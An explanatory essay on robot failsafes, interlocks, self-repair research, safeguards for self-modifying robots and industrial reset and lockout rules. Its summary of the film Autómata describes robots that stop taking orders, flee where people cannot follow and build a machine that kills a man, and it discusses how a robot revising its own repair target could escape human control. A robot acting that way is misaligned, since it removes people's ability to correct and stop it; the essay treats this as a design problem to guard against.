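# Failsafes that stop robots repairing themselves, and safety limits that conflict with a robot's task

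## What a robot failsafe does and what counts as self-repair

A failsafe is a built-in mechanism that puts a machine into a state judged safe when it detects a fault or danger. For a robot, that state is often a standstill, with the motors off and the brakes on. Some robots need a person's help to leave this state, and some are not allowed to repair, restart or alter themselves. These limits prevent accidents, but they can also keep a robot from doing the work it was built to do.

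Suppose a tracked robot is searching a collapsed building when falling debris pulls a plug halfway out of the motor that drives its left track. Its camera has detected a person pinned under a beam forty metres ahead. The robot has an arm that could push the plug back in and then help to move the beam. But its failsafe cuts power to both tracks as soon as the motor signal drops out, and keeps it off until a technician has inspected the robot. Every part of the failsafe has worked as intended, and the robot must wait because the technician cannot enter until someone has shored up the walls.

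Engineers call the shutdown in this story a trip, which is an automatic shutdown triggered by a protective device. The tracks then stay off because of an interlock, a device or piece of logic that blocks an action until a stated condition holds. Here the condition is a manual reset, meaning a person must deliberately act before the stopped machine may start again. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) distinguishes interlocks, which change what the machine can do next, from alarms, which give people information.

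### What a failsafe protects

The stop in the collapsed building could serve three purposes. It protects people nearby, because a track that responds to its controller only some of the time could swing the robot into a rescuer. It also protects the robot, because a motor running on a bad signal could burn out. Any rule or device that makes a machine avoid damage to itself counts as self-protection. Finally, the stop protects human authority over the robot, because only the technician may restart it. People decide whether the robot is fit to work and can rely on it to stay off.

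Large installations often use separate systems to protect equipment and people. Sakharov's main case is the LHC, the proton collider that CERN runs in a 26.7-kilometre ring near Geneva. One system protects the machine from the energy stored in its beams and magnets, and another, the Access Safety System, protects people by making entry to the tunnel depend on the state of the accelerator. Either kind of harm can occur without the other, since an event that hurts nobody may shut the accelerator for a long time, and one that does little damage to equipment may require an immediate evacuation.

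A machine can repair itself without weakening human authority over it. *Dalek* (2026) describes experiments on a machine that rebuilds and restarts itself after damage. Tasks, specifications and diagnoses from outside the machine determined what it should repair and whether the result was acceptable, and the machine supplied only the means. If the radio link held, the technician outside the collapsed building could work the same way, finding the loose plug on the camera image and ordering the arm to push it in. A total ban on self-repair rules this out, so it may forbid more than is necessary to protect human authority.

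A stop that serves one purpose can work against another. Designers build an emergency stop to end motion as fast as possible, even if the sudden halt damages the machine, because they put people ahead of equipment. A thermal cut-out that switches off a robot's motor during a rescue puts the motor ahead of the person being rescued. A stop can also protect one person while endangering another. If a robot's arm is holding a slab off someone's legs, cutting its power protects a bystander from the moving arm but drops the slab, unless the brakes can hold the weight.

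### Self-repair, restart and self-modification

Self-repair means that a robot restores a function it has lost, by replacing parts, healing material or changing how it moves. A restart returns a machine to operation after an automatic shutdown, and is enough only if nothing needs repair. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (Willeke, 2016) gives an example that involves both restarts and repair. An overvoltage trips a circuit breaker, and many magnet power supplies lose power. Most need only a restart, but during the recovery the staff find that one is damaged and needs repair, probably because it already had a hidden defect. The healthy supplies and the damaged one look alike from outside until someone tries to switch them on, which is one reason designers hesitate to let a machine restart unattended.

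Robots in laboratories have shown each form of self-repair. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots from bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at magnetic tips. One robot shed a dead bar and picked up a working one in its place. *VSL-Skin* (2026) covers healing material. An overload can fracture the metal strut inside a cell of a robot's skin, and one heating cycle restores the cell's function.

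Changing how a damaged robot moves might let it walk again on a broken leg, but it doesn't repair the leg. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) sorts most earlier work on this kind of adaptation into two approaches. In self-modelling, the robot moves, measures the result and builds a model of its altered body. In control-adaptation, it looks directly for movements that work, without modelling its body first.

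Self-modification means that a robot changes its body or software beyond its original design, whether or not anything was broken. Wyder and colleagues also give an example of this. A pyramid-shaped robot made of six working bars picked up a seventh, used it as a walking stick, and went down a 10-degree slope more than 66.5% faster. Each step covered less ground than before but took 16 seconds instead of 36, and the speed varied a good deal. Operators controlled the bars by keyboard in every physical run, so the robot did not decide to change its body in either example.

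Repair is hard to separate from modification in practice. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) lists the ability to self-modify and a supply of spare parts as requirements for self-repair. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) describes a robot that tightens screws on its own body, using the same movement to repair itself and to attach hooks so that it can carry more bags. *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (2019) proposes a method that is both repair and modification, in which a damaged robot keeps its old controller and deforms its body until that controller works again.

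*Dalek* offers a usable test, which is whether the machine returned to a target that someone had set before the repair began. A designer who wants to allow repair but forbid modification has to check the result in this way, because taking away the robot's screwdriver would prevent both.

A robot can also talk a person through the repair, an option between self-repair and waiting for a technician. In an experiment in *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), an animated robot face guided participants in repairing a wiring puzzle with ten numbered wires, where the correct connections depended on whether a sticker was blue or green. A rescuer with no training could restore the tracked robot in this way. The rescuer would do the physical work, but one who cannot judge the instructions would have less authority over the outcome than a technician.

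### Where the limit sits

A designer can put the limit in a circuit. A relay, which is an electrically operated switch, sits in the supply line to the motors. When a fault signal arrives, the relay opens and cuts the current, so no program can drive the motors. To override it, someone must be at the machine with a key, a tool or a piece of wire to bridge the contacts. Workers do this often enough that many reports of accidents with interlocked machinery describe a deliberate bypass. This design is unsuitable for the robot in the rubble, because nobody can get in to bridge the relay.

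Circuits are also faster than software. Sakharov breaks the response of an active protection system into detecting the fault, evaluating it, sending the signal, moving the actuator and waiting for the machine to reach its protected state. Together, these steps must take less time than remains before harm becomes unavoidable, so software that is too slow cannot replace a hardware interlock. If a program takes a tenth of a second to evaluate a fault, a robot arm moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres in that time. At the LHC, some faults become dangerous within one or a few turns of the beam, and each turn takes about 90 microseconds.

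The limit can instead sit in software separate from the planner, the program that chooses the robot's actions. One example is a safety filter, which checks each command from the planner and alters any that would break a limit. ATLAS, one of the LHC's large detectors, uses the same separation, with a dedicated safety system that can bring equipment into a safe state independently of routine control. An engineer with the right credentials can override a software limit remotely by changing a setting. The engineer then has to retest the system, and remote access also allows mistakes and intrusions. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) advises against trusting critical protection to complex software that runs under an operating system and needs the general computer network.

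The third possibility is a rule that the planner weighs against its other goals. If the planner adds 100 points for reaching the trapped person and subtracts 60 for the risk of ruining a motor, the robot drives on. With a penalty of 150, it would stop. An override needs no extra step and no human involvement, because it is part of the ordinary calculation for choosing an action. Only this arrangement can take the person under the beam into account without someone having foreseen the case or stepped in. It is also the weakest of the three. If the camera software mistakes a coat for a person, the same calculation lifts the limit, and a rule meant to secure human authority offers little protection if a large enough reward can outweigh it.

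### The two errors

Wherever the limit is placed, it can act when it should not or fail to act when it should. *Introduction to Machine Protection* (2016) gives an example of the first error, in which a temperature sensor reads a wrong value and so switches off a magnet's power and stops the beam, although there was no risk. This is a spurious trip, one that occurs although nothing threatens the machine or anyone near it. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard terms of the process industry, in which a fault that can cause a spurious trip is a "safe failure", on the assumption that stopping is harmless, and a fault that blocks a needed trip is a "dangerous failure".

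Lowering one error usually raises the other because safe and dangerous situations can produce the same reading. A motor draws more current both when its track jams and when the robot climbs steep rubble. A low trip threshold catches nearly every jam but also halts the robot on many climbs. A higher threshold lets the robot finish those climbs but misses some jams. Willeke suggests setting thresholds low while a machine is new and raising them as operators gain experience with it.

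With a second sensor, designers can let either one stop the machine, which reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, or require both to agree, which does the opposite. The table shows the results if each sensor misses 1% of real hazards, gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, and fails independently of the other.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
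| Two sensors, either can trip | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Willeke's remedy is also a third sensor, and *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) notes that safety engineers often choose two-out-of-three voting to balance the two errors. The paper also describes requiring a quorum before a system acts as conservative. This is true of moving, but a robot that needs a quorum before it stops will keep going despite a hazard that only one of its sensors can detect.

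The good figures in the last row assume that failures are independent, which is often untrue in real machines. When two protective devices must both fail before harm follows, Sakharov gives the approximate probability of joint failure as c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the devices' separate failure probabilities and c is the probability that one shared cause disables both. If q₁ and q₂ are 1% and c is only 0.1%, joint failure is eleven times as likely as it would be without the shared cause.

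Jahanian and colleagues found such a weakness in a gas-fired boiler. Its safety system shuts the gas valves if two of three level sensors report very low water, but the program corrects all three readings with the same pressure measurement. The chance that a given pair of level sensors both read falsely high was about 2 in 10 million, compared with about 4 in 10,000 for a falsely high reading from the main pressure sensor, which would by itself prevent the shutdown.

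People notice a spurious trip at once, but a dead sensor can go unnoticed until the hazard occurs. Designers therefore arrange the wiring so that a broken part causes a trip. The boiler's system has to send a continuous signal to keep the gas flowing, so a cut wire shuts the valves. At the LHC, the magnets that throw the beam out of the ring must fire if the cable that triggers them comes loose. This design accepts more spurious trips in return for fewer missed hazards, and it is sound wherever stopping is safe.

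### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A railway signal is the classic example of a machine that is safe when it stops working. In one common type of semaphore, a wire holds the arm up at an angle to show "clear". If the wire breaks, the arm falls to horizontal, which means "stop", and the worst result is usually a late train. The design covers only the failures its makers foresaw. During a blizzard at Abbots Ripton in England in 1876, signals stuck at "clear". An express ran into a coal train, a second express hit the wreckage, and thirteen people died.

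Unlike the horizontal arm, an aircraft in flight can't safely stop when a fault occurs, so its control system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. In a typical arrangement, three computers calculate the same command, and a comparison circuit rejects the one that disagrees so that the flight can continue on the other two. If those two later disagree, the circuit can't identify which is right, so the automatic system disconnects and the pilot takes over. This design requires duplicate computers, hydraulics and power supplies, and a shared cause can still make the duplicates fail together.

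The tracked robot can stand still in the rubble without falling, so its designers treated it like the train. They could have made it partly fail-operational, for instance by letting it crawl at walking pace on its one good track and its arm. That might be worth the extra risk to the rescuers and the motor if someone is lying under a beam ahead, but a sensor that monitors the motor signal can't detect a person there.

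## The ban on self-repair in the film Autómata and what self-repairing robots can do

Gabe Ibáñez's science-fiction film *Autómata* (2014) takes place in 2044, about twenty years after solar flares killed more than 99% of the world's population. The survivors built humanoid robots called Pilgrims to help them rebuild. Every Pilgrim operates under two supposedly unchangeable protocols. It may not harm any form of life, and it may not repair or modify itself or another robot. Unlike Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the protocols do not require a robot to protect itself.

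As stated, the ban has no exception for emergencies and also covers repairs by other robots. A Pilgrim standing next to the tracked robot in the collapsed building could not have pushed its loose plug back in.

The plot follows Jacq Vaucan, an insurance investigator for the company that makes the Pilgrims, after a police officer shoots a robot that he claims was modifying itself. Overriding the repair ban should destroy a Pilgrim's processor, but someone has found a way around this. When a technician installs an altered processor in a robot named Cleo, Cleo begins to repair itself. Cleo and three other robots later take Jacq into the desert. They ignore his orders, but the rule against harm still compels them to keep him alive. The robots then design and build a new machine, which breaks that rule by pushing a man off a cliff.

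### Reasons to forbid self-repair

*Automata (2014)*, a review of the film's science by a robotics professor at Texas A&M University, calls the ban inexplicable (Murphy, 2023). A defender could make a reasonable case for it. Repair can become redesign, because a robot that can replace a worn part can also fit a different one. A robot that has changed itself is no longer the machine its makers tested. And as long as robots need people to repair them, people keep some control over them. The film's plot fits this argument, since its robots progress from repairing themselves to building a machine that no longer obeys the rule against harm.

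The point about testing is correct, but it also applies to damage and to human repairs. A Pilgrim with a bent knee is in an untested condition, and the ban keeps it that way until someone repairs it. A human technician can also fit the wrong part, which is a reason to check a robot after every repair, whoever carried it out. Self-repair does add one danger, because a faulty repair program could make the same mistake on every robot that runs it, possibly overnight with nobody watching, while a careless technician usually spoils one robot at a time.

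Dependence on human repair is a weak everyday control, because a disobedient robot might run for months before anything important breaks, whereas an off switch works at once. The ban is more useful as a last resort, for robots that no longer respond to the switch. In the film, the altered robots have stopped taking orders and plan to move to a radioactive area where people cannot follow. They have nuclear batteries that could power a robot indefinitely, but if they couldn't repair themselves, they would eventually wear out there. The drawback of the ban is that all the obedient robots also have to stop and wait for repair at every breakdown.

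Who does the repairs also matters. In the film, illegal technicians called clocksmiths modify robots without the manufacturer's permission. In reality, a robot may need a person's hands but little of their judgement. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (Frederiksen, 2026), a robot talked 20 people through a wiring puzzle like the one in the previous section. Nineteen finished, and they did not need to understand the circuit to do so. They rated the robot's trustworthiness and competence at 4.87 out of 7, compared with 5.74 in an earlier online version of the task. Frederiksen suggests that handling real connectors may have made people more cautious. A cautious helper might refuse an odd instruction, but the experiment did not test this.

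### Murphy's objection

Murphy objects mainly on practical grounds, arguing that a self-repairing robot is more efficient and economical because it can keep working. Suppose a robot breaks down once every 200 working hours and then waits 20 hours for a technician. It is available 91% of the time. If it can repair itself in one hour, availability rises to 99.5%. Even if one self-repair in five fails and a technician is still needed, the robot is available almost 98% of the time. The gain is larger where a technician would take weeks to arrive or could not come at all.

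A company saves money this way only if the robot's ability to repair itself costs less than the lost hours. Scientific American's *Could the Self-Repairing Star Wars Droid L3-37 Come to Life?* (2018) reports Murphy's view that robots that can rearrange themselves could also cost less to produce than robots built for a single set of tasks. She pointed out that scavenged hardware, electronics and software would be hard to fit together. The savings are therefore most plausible for robots with standard spare parts.

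Murphy also rejects what she takes to be the film's likely reason for the ban, that a robot able to diagnose its own faults must have a larger, more general intelligence. In most diagnostic systems, she says, the intelligence is the designer's. People write a model of how the parts affect one another, and the program runs readings through it. *Ability to self-repair isn't the same as consciousness* (Savoie, 2015) makes a similar point with factory equipment that clears its own jams.

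This is a good answer to the fear that a robot repairing itself has become conscious. It doesn't answer the worry about safety, because a robot can fit the wrong arm without understanding anything. Murphy also points out that, with current technology, engineers have to specify the parts, tools and actions for a repair in advance and make them compatible. This helps with safety, because if they can list every repair a robot is able to make, they can also test each one before the robot leaves the factory. How reassuring this is depends on how far real robots have gone beyond the repairs their designers listed.

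### From diagnosis to spare parts

Murphy uses NASA's Deep Space One probe as an example of diagnosis with a human-written model. In May 1999 the probe ran an experimental program, Remote Agent, which had a model of how the components were connected and affected one another. The program compared the model's predicted readings with the actual ones. When they differed, it searched for the most likely fault that would explain the difference, then for commands that would restore the lost function. Controllers staged several faults to test it. When an electronics unit appeared to have failed, the program recovered the unit by reactivating it. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, it switched to a way of steering that did not need that thruster.

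The International Space Station's robots went on to replace physical parts. In May 2014, according to Savoie, the two-armed robot Dextre and the larger Canadarm became the first robotic system to repair itself on board the station, when Dextre swapped cameras on the system. Robots make repairs in space where sending an astronaut would be too expensive or dangerous, according to Communications of the ACM. Murphy told the reporter for Scientific American that people program and control Dextre, so the repair remained under human authority, but the film's ban would still have prevented it.

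A robot from 2006 depended less on its designers' knowledge. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged machine with eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint and two tilt sensors. The machine started without a description of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then produced 15 candidate models of the body that could account for the readings, and searched for the next movement on which the models' predictions differed most. If half of the models predict that a movement will tip the robot to the left and the other half predict that it will stay level, making that movement shows which half is wrong.

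After 16 rounds, the program used the most accurate model to work out a way of walking. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its best earlier model, the robot repeated the cycle, found that one leg had become shorter, and generated a new gait that carried it forward. The team compared this method with two that chose movements at random, running 30 experiments with each method before the damage and 30 after it. All the methods used 16 physical movements and about 250,000 internal simulations. The robot identified the structure of its body more often, and detected the shortened leg better, when it chose movements that would distinguish between the models.

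Making fewer movements is also safer. Older trial-and-error methods could take hundreds or thousands of physical tests. Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover can't risk that many, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

This robot is a partial exception to Murphy's claim about designers' models because it inferred the layout of its own body. However, its designers still limited the kinds of body it could model. Every model was a flat arrangement of eight limbs, and after the damage only the limb lengths could change. The models could not include a slipping motor, so the robot would have had to represent one as a limb of the wrong length.

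*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing it. Before any damage occurs, a simulation of the intact robot estimates how well each of many gaits will work. After an injury, the robot tries a promising gait, measures the result, and adjusts its estimates for similar gaits before choosing the next one. In less than two minutes, it found a gait that worked. Communications of the ACM describes an injured robot whose new gait was faster than its original walking program. After a different injury, the robot moved more easily on its back.

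The two methods suit different kinds of damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* notes that searching directly for a new gait often relies on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation. Self-modelling can handle very large changes, though it needs more data. It also has a safety advantage, because it produces a description of the altered body that an engineer can inspect, whereas a direct search produces only a gait that worked when the robot tried it.

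None of these walking robots got its leg back, but robots built from the bar-shaped Truss Links from Columbia University, which Wyder and colleagues described in *Science Advances* in July 2025, can replace a failed part. When a link's battery falls below a critical level, it is programmed to contract fully and pull in the magnets at its tips, which detaches it from the rest of the robot. In the replacement experiment, a pyramid-shaped robot latched on to a spare link and then dropped the dead one, which rolled away down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position. It lifted the spare a little over three minutes into the recording and was walking with it again after about six.

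Success depended heavily on the surroundings and on the operator. The robot could pick up the spare only because it was on a slope. When the researchers drove three simpler shapes off a 30-centimetre ledge to break them apart, the operator reassembled each shape at least once, but several other attempts failed, some because the links had rolled out of reach. Folding a flat arrangement into a pyramid was harder. Over 37 attempts, the team kept adjusting the course while the operator learned the controls, and the first pyramid came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. A person still has to make most of the decisions, so Murphy's self-repairing robot that simply keeps working is some way off.

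Hod Lipson, who worked on both the 2006 robot and the Truss Links, argues that this will have to change. "We can't rely on humans to maintain these machines," he says in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, because people are handing over so much of their lives to robots. In his group's latest experiment, described in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an operator steered a robot so that it docked with spare modules one after another and assembled them into a second robot of the same design. The copy then separated, and the parent kept all its own modules. The team did this with a three-module and a five-module robot, and describes the results as preliminary.

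Humanoids that change their own batteries are closer to everyday use. The Chinese company UBTech introduced one, the Walker S2, in July 2025 and says it can swap its battery pack in about three minutes without help. The robot exchanges one pack for another of the same type at a dedicated station. This is the sort of repair Murphy has in mind, with every part and movement planned in advance. It is hard to see what banning it would protect people from.

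### Where repair ends and alteration begins

The six-link pyramid in the previous section used its extra link as a walking stick, which made it faster but repaired nothing. Wyder and colleagues' measurements support the reported 66.5% gain in downhill speed. With the extra link, the robot covered 0.198 of its body length per step instead of 0.267, but each step took less than half as long. One body length is 24.5 centimetres, so the speed rose from about 0.18 to 0.30 centimetres per second. The researchers left out stretches in which a robot got stuck on an uneven surface or crawled off the course, so the gain applies to walking without these problems.

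Picking up the seventh link, which served as a walking stick, was clearly an alteration. In the replacement experiment, the link that failed was also a walking stick, and the robot picked up a spare with much the same movements as when it had first acquired one. This time the movements counted as a repair, only because the robot had already had a walking stick before the link failed.

The defender of the ban is therefore right that repair can gradually become redesign. The test from *Dalek* can still separate them by comparing the result with a target set in advance, but the Truss Links show how it could fail. If a robot may update its own target after each change, the altered design becomes the standard for the next repair. After enough rounds, the robot could be a very different machine even though no single change counted as an alteration. For the test to work, humans have to control the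 target.

Some repairs fit the test easily because the designers have planned both the damage and the recovery. The struts in the robot skin from the previous section regain their function after one heating cycle, so *VSL-Skin* proposes making some sections weak on purpose, to break first and protect the expensive parts behind them.

Others are harder to classify. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (2026) mentions an established approach in which a damaged group of robot modules rebuilds its original structure at a smaller scale with its remaining modules. The smaller version may carry a camera as well as the original did but be too weak to hold up a beam. A useful repair target must therefore specify whatever the robot's safety and task depend on, not just its shape. The EU Machinery Regulation draws a comparable line based on whether a modification to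 a machine creates a new hazard.

The walking stick would fail such a test if safety depended on the robot keeping to a predictable path. It made the robot faster on average but less steady. The distance per step had a standard deviation of 0.149 body lengths, compared with 0.006 for the six-link pyramid without the stick, and the robot tended to turn away from the direction of the slope. Someone who had tested the robot without the stick and marked a safe place to stand beside its path could no longer rely on that mark.

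### How a longer arm undoes a safety check

Two surveys from 2026 examine this problem in robots that keep changing after delivery. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes five parts of a deployed humanoid that may change: its control policy, perception, memory, planning and body. A change in one can affect the others. Earlier research on software agents that modify themselves had found that risk can build up through the model, memory, tools and workflows, and Nguyen and colleagues add the body to this list. If the robot's internal description of its body is out of date, every safety check that uses it can go wrong.

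*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that keeps missing a grasp and learns a correction. The correction may stop working once someone replaces the gripper. Replacing a part can also make a safety limit stop working.

Suppose a robot has a worn arm 0.8 metres long, and the only spare is one metre long. Both arms weigh 5 kilograms per metre and swing horizontally from the shoulder at 1.5 radians per second (about 86 degrees per second). A scanner monitors the floor and stops the arm when a person comes within 1.2 metres of the shoulder. The electronics take 0.1 seconds to react, and then a brake applies a torque of 10 newton-metres.

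The brake stops the arm in a time of I × ω / τ, where I is the arm's moment of inertia (its resistance to a change in rotation), ω is its speed of rotation and τ is the braking torque. For a uniform bar that swings from one end, I is one third of the mass times the square of the length. The new arm is 25% longer and 25% heavier, so its moment of inertia is 1.25³, or about 1.95, times that of the old one.

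| | Old arm | New arm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 m | 1.0 m |
| Mass | 4 kg | 5 kg |
| Speed at the tip | 1.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Braking time | 0.13 s | 0.25 s |
| Distance the tip travels while braking | 8 cm | 19 cm |
| Scanner distance needed | 1.16 m | 1.56 m |

The last row assumes that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and that the arm must stop before the person comes within reach. The old arm did so with 4 centimetres to spare. With the new arm, a person who triggers the scanner at 1.2 metres is 20 centimetres outside the arm's reach and covers that distance in an eighth of a second. By then the brake has barely started to act, and the tip is still moving at 1.35 metres per second.

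In this example, the new arm is sound, the brake delivers its full torque, and the scanner triggers at the distance the safety engineer chose. But the engineer calculated that distance using the length of the original arm, and the robot changed that length. If the robot's job was to lift boxes from a shelf, it might even do this better than before, so measuring its performance would not reveal the problem.

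### Permitting some changes and blocking others

Nguyen and colleagues propose a series of checks that a change must pass before the robot adopts it. A limit on the size of each change, which they call a trust region, makes mistakes easier to notice and reverse. A verification gate then tests the change in a physics simulator or a learned model of the world before the real robot uses it. The next check rejects any change that worsens one of a set of safety-critical skills, even if overall performance improves. The last tests whether the robot's new objectives still match what its operator wants. Throughout, people can pause the process, return the robot to an earlier state known to be good, and lock certain components against modification.

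A working verification gate would simulate a person walking up to the robot and show that the long arm stops too late at normal speed. It could still allow the arm to move at 0.15 radians per second, a tenth of that speed, because the arm would then stop in time with the scanner still set to 1.2 metres. The robot could carry on slowly until a person had moved the scanner boundary out to at least 1.56 metres and approved full speed. In the collapsed building, a slow arm might be enough to push in a plug.

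If the gate's simulation still contained the old arm, the gate would wrongly approve full speed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the check is only as reliable as the model behind it, and a robot may have no sure way to detect that its model is wrong. In the 2006 experiments, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson found only a moderate correlation (0.425) between how much the predictions of the robot's candidate models differed and how inaccurate the models were. An independent measurement would be safer. Before allowing normal speed, a designer could require the robot to touch a fixed post with its fingertip to measure the arm's length, then make a slow swing and an emergency stop to test its braking.

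A limit on the size of changes is hard to apply to robot bodies because a change that looks small in software can have a large physical effect. A new arm might appear as a single number that has gone from 0.8 to 1.0, even though the braking time has almost doubled. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tying the limit to uncertainty instead. They describe a humanoid that has a new gripper but learned its model of the world with the old one. At first the robot may make only small corrections to its grasp, with a new check after a few attempts. As it gains experience and its predictions improve, it may make larger corrections. The scheme relies on accurate estimates of uncertainty, since a robot that underestimates its uncertainty about the new gripper would be allowed to make large corrections too early.

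Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, also works differently for bodies. Luo and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair objects the robot has damaged, and that wear is permanent. With the long arm, rollback could also create a hazard. Suppose the robot correctly updates its software for the new arm and slows down, and an operator notices and restores last week's version. That version was safe last week because the robot had a shorter arm. Each saved version should therefore include a record of the body it was tested with, and the robot should not move at full speed if its current body doesn't match that record.

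Locking components has a similar gap. Even if the designer had locked the scanner setting, it would still have become wrong when the arm changed. A lock on the scanner therefore needs a rule for when its setting is valid, in this case only with an arm no longer than 0.8 metres. An interlock could enforce this rule by reading an electronic tag in each arm and blocking full speed unless the tag is on an approved list. The robot could then fit an identical arm on its own and return to work after a short test, or fit a longer one and move slowly, but it could not alter the scanner, the brake or the list.

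Most of this protection does not yet exist as a complete system. Nguyen and colleagues found no humanoid that explicitly protects its safety-critical skills against later changes, and found that current safeguards largely do not cover changes to the body. They add that existing safety standards are written for machines with fixed, certified behaviour. Under such standards, a person must reassess a robot that has fitted itself with a longer arm, even if the robot's own tests were sound.

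## Factory robots that a person must restart

Industrial robots already work under a narrower version of the rule in *Autómata*. A robot behind a safety fence may run for weeks without help, but if someone opens the gate, it stops and normally stays still until a person restarts it, even if nothing is wrong with it. The rule forbids self-restarting but not self-repair as such, and many factory robots change their own grippers at a tool rack mid-shift. After a stop, though, the rule also largely prevents self-repair, because a robot can't fetch a spare part without power to its motors.

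### One stop, from the gate to the start button

Suppose a robot stacks cartons inside a fenced cell, and a carton jams on the conveyor that feeds it. When an operator opens the gate, a switch on the gate breaks two separate circuits, so the safety controller can detect the opening even if one cable is damaged. The controller then starts a protective stop, a stop that a safeguard triggers to protect people. The arm brakes for 1.2 seconds, then the controller cuts the power to the motors and mechanical brakes hold the arm in place.

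A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.9 metres in that time. If the arm can reach to within a metre of the gate, the operator could get to the arm while it is still moving. For cells like this, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires a lock that keeps the gate shut until the danger has passed. The operator presses a button to request entry, and the gate unlocks once the arm has stopped.

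The operator pulls out the crushed carton, leaves the cell and closes the gate, but the robot remains still. The operator then presses a reset button. Under ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, this button must be a separate, hand-operated device outside the danger zone, with a good view of the zone. It may work only if all the safety functions are in order, and pressing it must not set anything moving. It only allows the control system to accept a separate start command, which the operator gives with another button.

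Sometimes a pallet or a machine blocks the operator's view of part of the cell from the reset button. Designers can then put a second button in the hidden area, and the outer button works only after the operator has pressed the inner one on the way out. They can also require everyone who enters to take a key from the gate, so that the robot cannot start until all the keys are back.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, applies these principles to robot cells. ISO (2025) published a new edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot alone, as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished cell with its fence, gripper and conveyors. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the new edition changed the requirements for resets and for the restart interlock. The interlock keeps a robot still after a safeguard has acted until someone resets it. IDEC,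 which makes industrial switches, also lists a section on remote control and a "single point of control", which means that nobody can start the robot from elsewhere while one person is moving it from a handheld control panel.

### Why the robot may not clear its own stop

A gate switch can detect that the gate is closed, but not that the cell is empty. A colleague may have shut the gate while the operator was kneeling behind a pallet. Suppose people open the gate 20 times a day, 250 days a year, and one closing in 10,000 leaves someone inside. A robot that restarted whenever the gate closed would start up with a person in the cell about once every two years. If a person had to press a reset button first, and overlooked only one in a hundred of these cases, the robot would do so about once in 200 years.

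All of that improvement comes from the operator looking before pressing the button. Pressing it out of habit adds almost nothing, so what the operator can see from the button matters as much as the button itself.

The robot's diagnosis of its own condition may also be wrong. A frayed cable can trigger a fault, then make contact again and appear sound while the damage gets worse. A robot that cleared its own stops might restart dozens of times before anyone noticed. If the controller itself is faulty, the same fault could affect its check that the robot is fit to run.

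These reasons don't apply if the robot drops a carton while the gate is closed. It can push the carton aside and try again, because no safeguard has acted and nobody has come in. The reasons also apply less strongly to the tracked robot in the collapsed building. In a factory, somebody can walk to the reset button in a minute. ISO (2025) limits Part 1 of the standard to industrial environments, but the tracked robot's designers gave it a factory-style reset for a place where no technician could reach the robot.

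### Emergency stops and lockout

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button on a yellow background. Under ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, the stop must be available at all times and override every other function. Once pressed, the button stays in until a person releases it by hand at that button. Releasing it allows the robot to be restarted but does not restart it.

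The Machinery Regulation has similar rules and requires the emergency stop to back up guards, not replace them. The stop must also not create additional risks, so a robot that carries steel plates with an electromagnet has to keep the magnet on when the arm halts. Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely because they can fall over when they lose power.

Neither kind of stop is enough to protect someone replacing a motor inside the cell. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a chapter from the US workplace safety regulator's technical manual, describes a typical accident in which a worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch and the arm struck the worker's hand.

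Lockout is meant to prevent this. The US rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Workers shut the machine down, use a device that physically cuts its energy supply, and padlock that device. A stop button or a gate switch doesn't qualify, because it only sends a signal to the controls. The workers must then make any stored energy safe. A robot holding a 200-kilogram part 1.5 metres above the floor stores about 2,900 joules, which could drive the arm down if someone removed a brake, so they lower the arm or prop it up. Before starting work, they check that the machine is isolated, for instance by trying to start it.

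Each worker fits their own lock, and normally only that worker may remove it. If three people are working in the cell, the power stays off until all three have finished. An employer may remove an absent worker's lock only under a set procedure, which includes checking that the worker has left the site. The rule exempts minor tool changes and adjustments during production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to the work, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. The exemption might cover pulling out a jammed carton, but it would not cover replacing a motor.

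| | Protective stop | Emergency stop | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safeguard, such as the gate switch | A person who sees danger | A person about to do a repair |
| What keeps the robot still | The safety controller | The latched button | A padlocked energy isolator |
| How it normally ends | Reset from outside the cell, then start | Release at the same button, then start | Each worker removes a lock, then start |

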